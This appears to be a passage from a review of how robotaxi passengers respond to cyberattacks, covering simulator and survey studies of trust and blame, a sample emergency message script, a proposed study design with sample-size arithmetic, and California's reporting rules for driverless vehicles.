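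Stated intention to use the service is also a poor measure of whether people ride again. In the simulator, people answered within minutes of the attack and risked nothing by saying they would not ride again. Slade rode again once, although he dreaded it, and Fulop objected only to riding at night. A questionnaire that asks whether someone would use the service in general cannot detect such partial avoidance, but the operator's booking records could.

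The simulated attacks also lacked much of what made the real ones frightening. Participants did not face a person at the window and knew that researchers were nearby, so their responses to the simulated ransom demand might understate real fear. Their responses could also overstate the loss of trust, because each participant experienced two attacks in about an hour.

News reports, by contrast, describe real danger, but they over-represent passengers who had a bad experience and wanted to talk about it. Passengers who weren't bothered when their car was egged had less reason to call a reporter. The reports also don't show how often attacks happen. Waymo made 15 million trips in 2025, according to Griffith. If one trip in a million involved an attack like Fulop's, there would be about 15 a year, but a handful of news stories would be equally consistent with five or 50. Waymo describes such attacks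 as rare, which may be accurate, but no one can check unless the company publishes a count.

The reports also cannot separate the effect of an attack from its circumstances. Watson was alone at 3:30 a.m. and the glass was breaking, while Hunley was being egged by a man who seemed not to have seen him. Their different reactions may reflect the danger, their personalities or the help they received. The simulator study isolates the effect of an attack better because the same people took all three rides.

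### Passengers and perception attacks

Neither of the attacks that Alam and colleagues simulated affected the car's perception. In experiments with altered signs and road patches, Aliebrahimi put people in the driver's role, and Zhang, Chen and Xiong showed people short videos. These results don't show how a passenger in the back seat would react when the taxi fails to see a stop sign or brakes for a car that isn't there.

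Incidents on the street are only roughly comparable to adversarial attacks. The man who tried to cover the sensors of Moreno's taxi was making a crude attack on its perception. In Denver, the cones worked because the cars treat them as marking places they must not enter, although the man also blocked the cars with his own. The passengers in both cases could see who was responsible, whereas in an attack with a laser or an altered sign they would see only the result.

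Experiments on how passengers respond to attacks are hard to design, probably in part because an attack can feel the same as a software fault. If a taxi brakes hard for a car that isn't there, a passenger's immediate reaction may reveal little about attacks in particular. The event may also last only a few seconds, leaving the passenger little time to press anything. Volunteers would not feel the braking in a simulator without a moving base, and they would be at risk in a real car that runs a stop sign.

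Researchers could test how passengers respond by adapting the single-surprise test for drivers, using a closed track with a hidden safety driver and an empty junction. After an uneventful ride, the taxi would stop suddenly for no apparent reason. The researchers would later tell half of the passengers that an attacker had caused the stop and the other half that it was a fault, so that only the explanation differed. They would record whether passengers looked up, spoke, pressed the support button or reached for the door, and ask about trust only afterwards. Weeks later, they would ask the passengers whether they had taken a robotaxi since.

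Such a study would need more people than the simulator study. If 20% of passengers in one group and 40% in the other pressed the support button or booked another ride, the study would need about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

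## Telling passengers what is happening and restoring trust afterwards

Many passengers in the San Francisco and Wuhan incidents spent their time trying to find out what was happening. An operator may be unable to stop an attack, but it decides what to tell passengers during the attack and what to do for them afterwards.

### What a message has to settle

A passenger in a taxi that has stopped for no visible reason needs to know whether the car is safe, whether to stay in it, who is coming and when. Waymo's staff could not tell Sherman Watson when someone would come.

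The hardest question to answer is whether the car is safe, because an attack can mislead staff as well as software. Since nobody can check that at the time, staff can make a smaller claim, such as "The brakes and steering are responding", which passengers can partly confirm when they feel the taxi slow. If staff don't know the answer, they should say so and explain what the taxi will do in the meantime.

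Whether passengers should stay in the car depends on the road, so one recorded message cannot suit every stop. It may be sensible to get out if the car has stopped beside a pavement, but doing so on a ring road may be fatal.

A promised time helps only if the operator can keep it. In Wuhan, one screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. When the arrival time depends on police or traffic, staff can promise something they control, such as speaking to the passengers again in two minutes.

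Messages also have to be short. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a 25-word message takes 10 seconds, during which the reference taxi travels 139 m. Hard braking from 50 km/h lasts only 2.3 seconds, enough for about six words, so any explanation has to come after the stop.

### When the screen itself may be false

An attacker who controls the cabin screen can demand money or, worse, display a false order to get out, which could send passengers into traffic. Passengers could not tell from the screen that the order was false, so they need a second channel that the attacker does not control. Payre and colleagues proposed an independent warning of this kind for drivers.

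Two devices are not always two channels, as the Wuhan stoppage showed. An assessor can list what would make each channel fail:

| Channel | What could make it false or silent |
|---|---|
| Cabin screen | Malicious software in the cabin computer |
| Cabin speaker and microphone | The same software, if they share that computer; jamming of the car's link |
| Message in the operator's app | A break-in at the operator's servers |
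| Passenger's own call to the emergency services | Jamming of the mobile network; a flat battery |
| Printed card by the door | Someone swapping the card |

A voice from the speaker could also be fake. To guard against this, the operator could send a code word to the passenger's phone at booking, never show it in the cabin, and have staff say it before giving any instruction. An attacker who had taken over the cabin would not know the word unless they had also broken into the booking system.

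Passengers may still receive conflicting messages. The safest default in a moving car is to stay belted, pay nothing and call for help by phone. In a real fire, passengers have no time to compare messages, so an order to get out should include a reason they can check, such as smoke from the front of the car.

### A sample script for the reference ride

Suppose a ransom demand fills the screen while the taxi drives normally at 50 km/h. Staff can see data from the driving computer, which is separate from the cabin computer.

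| Time | Words | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | "Please keep your seat belts on. Staff are calling you." | Recorded voice |
| 20 s | "This is Sam from the taxi company. Your word is lantern." | Speaker and phone |
| 25 s | "The message on the screen is false. Please don't pay. The brakes and steering are responding." | Speaker and phone |
| 35 s | "The taxi will stop beside the pavement in Mill Road in about a minute. Please stay in until then." | Speaker and phone |
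| After the stop | "You can get out on the pavement side. Another taxi should be here in eight minutes." | Speaker and phone |
| Every two minutes | "I'm still here. The other taxi is four minutes away." | Speaker and phone |

Because the message names the street, passengers can check it against the signs outside. If staff had no reliable data about the brakes, the third message would become "We are checking the brakes, and the taxi is slowing down." If the taxi had to stop in a fast lane, staff would advise passengers to stay inside with their seat belts on, and would say the police were on their way only if that were true.

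The script is an illustration that nobody has tested, and the timings are targets.

### How much to tell

Research on explanations has mostly dealt with ordinary driving, but one study included a car whose explanations were often wrong. *A transparency paradox* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) had 39 people ride as passengers of a Level 4 car in a virtual-reality simulator at Oxford. Each took three rides of about four minutes while a voice explained the car's actions.

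On one ride, the voice gave vague explanations, calling every vehicle a "vehicle" and a red light a "traffic sign", which hid any mistakes by the perception software. On the other two rides, the explanations were specific, and the researchers planted errors in them, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. On one of these rides, 1 of 22 explanations was wrong, and on the other, 12 of 24 were. The car drove correctly throughout.

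| Average | Vague | Specific, 1 in 22 wrong | Specific, 12 in 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety, out of 7 | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety, out of 7 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over, out of 7 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Presses of a "confused, anxious or unsafe" button | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Specific explanations that were nearly always right made passengers feel about as safe as vague ones did. When the specific explanations were often wrong, passengers were significantly more anxious than they were on the other two rides. Each kind of explanation was given on a different route, so the roads may account for some of the differences.

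An attack may make the car misperceive the road, so automatic explanations would be least reliable when passengers most wanted them. If a mirror creates a false car and the voice announces "Stopping for the car ahead", passengers who see an empty road learn that the software has failed. "Slowing down to check the road" would be accurate whether or not the car ahead was real. However, six comments about the vague ride called its explanations unintelligible. Staff who know the cause should tell passengers.

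In an online survey for *Information vs situation*, Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) showed 206 licensed drivers pictures of a journey with a short narration. Half saw a display with only navigation and speed. The others saw a full display, with everything the car was processing and the action it recommended.

In one story, the car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view. People with the fuller display reported more trust and comfort during the slowdown, but trust did not differ significantly between the groups before or after it. The effect on trust was 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, meaning that in random pairs of one person from each group, the better-informed person gave the higher rating 21 percentage points more often than the lower one. The extra information had almost no effect on how much of the driving people would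 leave to the car.

The result suggests that information helps most when something surprising happens. But each group had the same display throughout, so the study does not show whether a message shown only then would work as well. The participants were also drivers imagining a car they could take over. Tanevska and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a conflicting result. When a situation seemed very risky, explanations that named a cause produced the least trust and no explanation produced the most. Giving no explanation could still be the worse choice, because people who know nothing may trust a car more than they should. If a message keeps passengers out of traffic, it has worked even if they trust the taxi less.

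People also differ in how much they want to know. At a workshop that Tanevska and colleagues held before the survey, some participants wanted the car to alert them only in an emergency, while others wanted to be able to see its reasoning at any time. A short message with more detail on request would suit both groups.

Bolzmacher, Panëels and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Security Perception in Shared Autonomous Shuttles*, surveyed 66 people and ran a small real-world test with 12. Passengers preferred brief messages that used more than one sense, including in emergencies and when the shuttle was running with reduced functions. Both men and women rejected a display showing where other passengers get on and off, and women more often preferred discreet security features. The preference for discretion supports sending messages to a taxi passenger's phone when someone hostile is at the window,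 because the person outside cannot hear them. The study recorded preferences, so it is weaker evidence of what people would understand under stress.

### A proposal for an airline-style briefing

Phil Morgan, a psychologist at Cardiff University, compares robotaxis with aircraft, where safety briefings, cards and videos prepare passengers for unlikely emergencies. In UNSW's *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles*, he argues that without similar preparation, users could have no idea what to do if a car traps them or runs a red light. The article describes no trial of this proposal.

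Morgan says that people revert to old habits within a month of a one-day awareness session, and he favours practice in simulated attacks. The effect of a card that riders read once when they sign up would probably fade in the same way. A 20-second briefing at the start of a ride would at least be recent. Passengers would find the door release and hear that the company never asks for money on the screen. The briefing might also frighten some people off, so a trial should count cancelled rides as well as correct responses.

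### Testing a message

A test for the reference ride could stage the same sudden stop for every participant and change only what they hear. One group would hear nothing, another would hear "Slowing down to check the road", and a third would hear this and also be told whether to stay in the car, who was coming and when.

Comparing the other groups with the silent group shows the effect of hearing a message. A calm voice may reassure people whatever it says, so a stricter control would be a message of the same length with no useful content. The route and the moment of the stop should be identical in every group, and every message should use the same voice.

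Understanding matters more than trust here, so the tester should first ask passengers whether it was safe to get out and who was coming, and mark the answers right or wrong. The analysis must include people who misunderstood, because the operator needs to know about their mistakes. The tester should also record whether anyone unbuckled, tried a door or pressed for help.

Trust can change within minutes. *How Can I Trust You*, a driving-simulator study, asked people aloud eight times per drive how much they trusted the system at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 7. It timed the questions partly by how long ago the last failure had ended, so the answers show recovery better than one questionnaire at the end would. But repeating the question may make people think about trust more than they otherwise would.

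Indirect measures are a poor substitute for asking passengers how anxious they are. In the Oxford study, eye movements did not correlate significantly with passengers' anxiety, and button presses correlated only weakly (0.31).

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, d, measured in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level:

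people per group, if each hears one message ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in total, if each hears both messages ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For half a standard deviation, these give 63 per group and 31 in total, which a correction for small samples raises to 64 and 34. On the Oxford safety scale, half a standard deviation is about 0.7 points out of 7.

The d in the smaller study refers to the spread of the differences between a person's two ratings. If those ratings are only weakly related, with a correlation of 0.2, detecting the same gap takes about 52 people. A sudden stop also surprises people only once, so separate groups are safer for a staged attack. Omeiza and colleagues could let everyone take every ride because the rides were ordinary, and they used all six possible orders. Three groups of 64 make 192 people, but comparing every pair of groups and correcting for the three comparisons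 takes about 85 people in each group.

Afterwards, the researchers must tell participants that they staged the event, explain why they hid it, and let them withdraw their data. They should also check whether anyone is still distressed, correct false beliefs about real taxis, and make sure participants know what the real emergency controls do.

### How a company's response affects trust

*Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (2026), a Cardiff-led study by Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues including Morgan, provides the best evidence on trust after an attack. In the first of its three online experiments, 163 people in the UK read a star-rated review of a fictional self-driving car, "Vehicle X". One of the ten ratings was for cyber readiness, the ability to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. Each group saw a different score for it, either 0.8, 3.0 or 4.8 stars out of 5.

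Everyone then watched an animation of a ride, seen from inside a car that met a bus five times. At the fifth meeting, the dashboard malfunctioned and a warning beeped. The researchers said this was a cyberattack and described how the company had responded. In the good version, the company followed its continuity plan, isolated the incident, reported it to the authorities on time, promptly informed customers and offered compensation. In the bad version, it had no plan and did none of these things.

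Average trust in the car fell from 79.7 out of 100 after the review to 34.2 at the end. The researchers repeated the experiment with 155 people in the UK and 155 in Japan, this time defining each of the ten features.

| Trust out of 100 | Car, before the ride | Car, after good response | Car, after bad response | Company, after good response | Company, after bad response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
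| UK, first experiment | 79.7 | 43.5 | 24.5 | 47.7 | 18.2 |
| UK, second experiment | 76.2 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 37.7 | 20.1 |
| Japan | 65.8 | 43.6 | 27.5 | 48.2 | 27.0 |

In all three experiments, the company's response affected trust in the company more than trust in the car. Even after a good response, trust in the car was far below where it had started.

The starting figure needs careful interpretation because people gave it after reading a review but before seeing the car drive. The first UK group's average trust in self-driving cars in general was initially only 36.6. The attack therefore left their trust in this car close to that level.

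The readiness rating had little lasting effect on trust. In the first experiment, final trust in the car averaged 37 with the high rating, 31 with the medium and 35 with the low, and the differences were not significant. Many participants may not have understood the term "cyber", since they ranked it the least desirable of the ten features. Once the researchers defined it, it rose to fifth place in both countries. With the term defined, a better rating raised trust before the ride, and just after the attack, trust in the high-rated car was about six points higher than in the others.

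Readiness also mattered more in the UK than in Japan. Among people who had seen the low rating, final trust in the car was 20 in the UK and 37 in Japan. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues suggest that British participants place more weight on companies managing risk in advance. The study used one online sample per country and a translated questionnaire, so the gap could also have other causes.

The damage to other companies' cars was smaller. In the first UK experiment, people's stated likelihood of using any self-driving car fell from 49.8 to 42.6 out of 100, while trust in self-driving cars in general rose slightly, from 36.6 to 41.1. This average response is much milder than the one in UNSW's article, which reports that most people tested in the UK, Japan and Australia would never get into a self-driving car again after a hack.

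### Why news of a fix may not restore trust

An experiment by Lim, Prendez, Boyle and Rajivan, published in 2025, had less hopeful results. Forty people used a driving simulator before, during and after a cyberattack on the car. Their trust fell and stayed low even after a faultless drive. Telling them the company had fixed the weakness did not significantly restore their trust.

The results may be compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Lim's team compared people who heard about a fix with people who heard nothing. The Cardiff team compared a good response with a disastrous one and had no group that heard nothing. Its result could therefore mean that a good response repairs trust, that a bad one destroys more of it, or both. The two experiments agree if the Cardiff result came mainly from the bad response lowering trust.

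The messages also differed in content. A fix deals only with the technical weakness, whereas the Cardiff company also owned up quickly and paid compensation. The experiment cannot show which of these mattered, because participants always read about them together.

Sample size could explain the rest. If Lim's two groups had 20 people each, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a very large effect, about 0.9 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The first Cardiff experiment found a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations for trust in the car, which a study with groups of 20 would miss about four times in ten.

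Lim's participants also experienced an attack that interfered with their driving, while the Cardiff participants watched an animation of a failing dashboard at home. Losing control may leave a stronger impression than reading about it. A taxi passenger's situation falls between the two, because the passenger isn't driving but still has a stake in what happens.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving groups no news, news of a fix, or news of a fix with compensation, and then taking everyone on another ride. Until then, an operator should expect a poor response to reduce passengers' trust and should not count on a good response to restore it.

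Higher trust isn't always the right goal, because passengers are right to stay away if the weakness remains. Compensation does not make a taxi safer. An operator that announces a fix should say what it changed and who checked it.

### Who gets the blame

In the Cardiff experiments, people also rated how far they agreed that the company was most to blame for the attack. In the first experiment, agreement averaged 55.7 out of 100 after a good response and 69.8 after a bad one. The pattern was the same in the second experiment, where the averages after good and bad responses were 57.5 and 70.6 respectively in the UK, and 49.3 and 57.9 in Japan.

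It was reasonable for people given the bad version to blame the company more for the attack, and not just for its conduct afterwards. They learned that the company had never had a plan for such incidents, which is a failure from before the attack.

Marcinkiewicz and colleagues argue that people's judgment of whether the response was appropriate explains the effect, because the gap in blame nearly disappeared once they adjusted for that judgment. This is weak evidence, because the two versions differed so much that people's judgments mostly reflected which version they had read. Adjusting for those judgments therefore removes the difference under study.

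People who had seen a high readiness rating of 4.8 stars still agreed strongly that the company could have prepared better, with scores of 77 after a good response and 89 after a bad one. The questions did not measure how people would divide blame between the company and the attacker.

### What operators must report and provide

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The rules add reporting on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, and widen the reporting of collisions, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). These duties overlap with the federal crash-reporting order, and separate state requirements for robotaxi services still apply, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*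 (2026).

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the clearest duty towards passengers. A company that wants to test passenger cars without a driver must certify that staff and passengers can talk to each other if a failure or another condition endangers them. It must monitor the link through a redundant network and describe what happens if the link fails. Each car also needs a cabin indicator that shows when the automation is driving.

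Since July 2026, the rules have required staff for cars under 10,001 pounds to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, but they set no time limit for answering passengers. An assessor could apply the same 30-second limit to the Support button and test it while passengers in many cars call at once.

Emergency officials can also order a fleet to avoid an area, and the company must pass the order to its cars within two minutes. To a passenger, the detour could look like the unannounced route change in Alam and colleagues' simulator. The clause on these orders doesn't mention telling passengers, so the operator should have a message ready, such as "The fire service has closed this street."

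To get a permit for commercial service, a company must submit a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the car is acceptably safe. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to cover cybersecurity and to describe how the company responds to incidents, rehearses its plans, investigates afterwards and shares information with third parties. The rules give first responders and the DMV as examples of third parties, but not passengers.

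These reports mostly record what a car did, so an attack may be hard to find in them. A taxi that brakes for a false obstacle could appear as a hard-braking event. A taxi that runs an altered stop sign might draw a police notice, which the company must answer within 72 hours, according to Covington. A ransom message on the screen of a taxi that drives normally may fit none of the categories. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to report on attacks to the approval authority, but passengers might learn the cause only if the operator chose to tell them.
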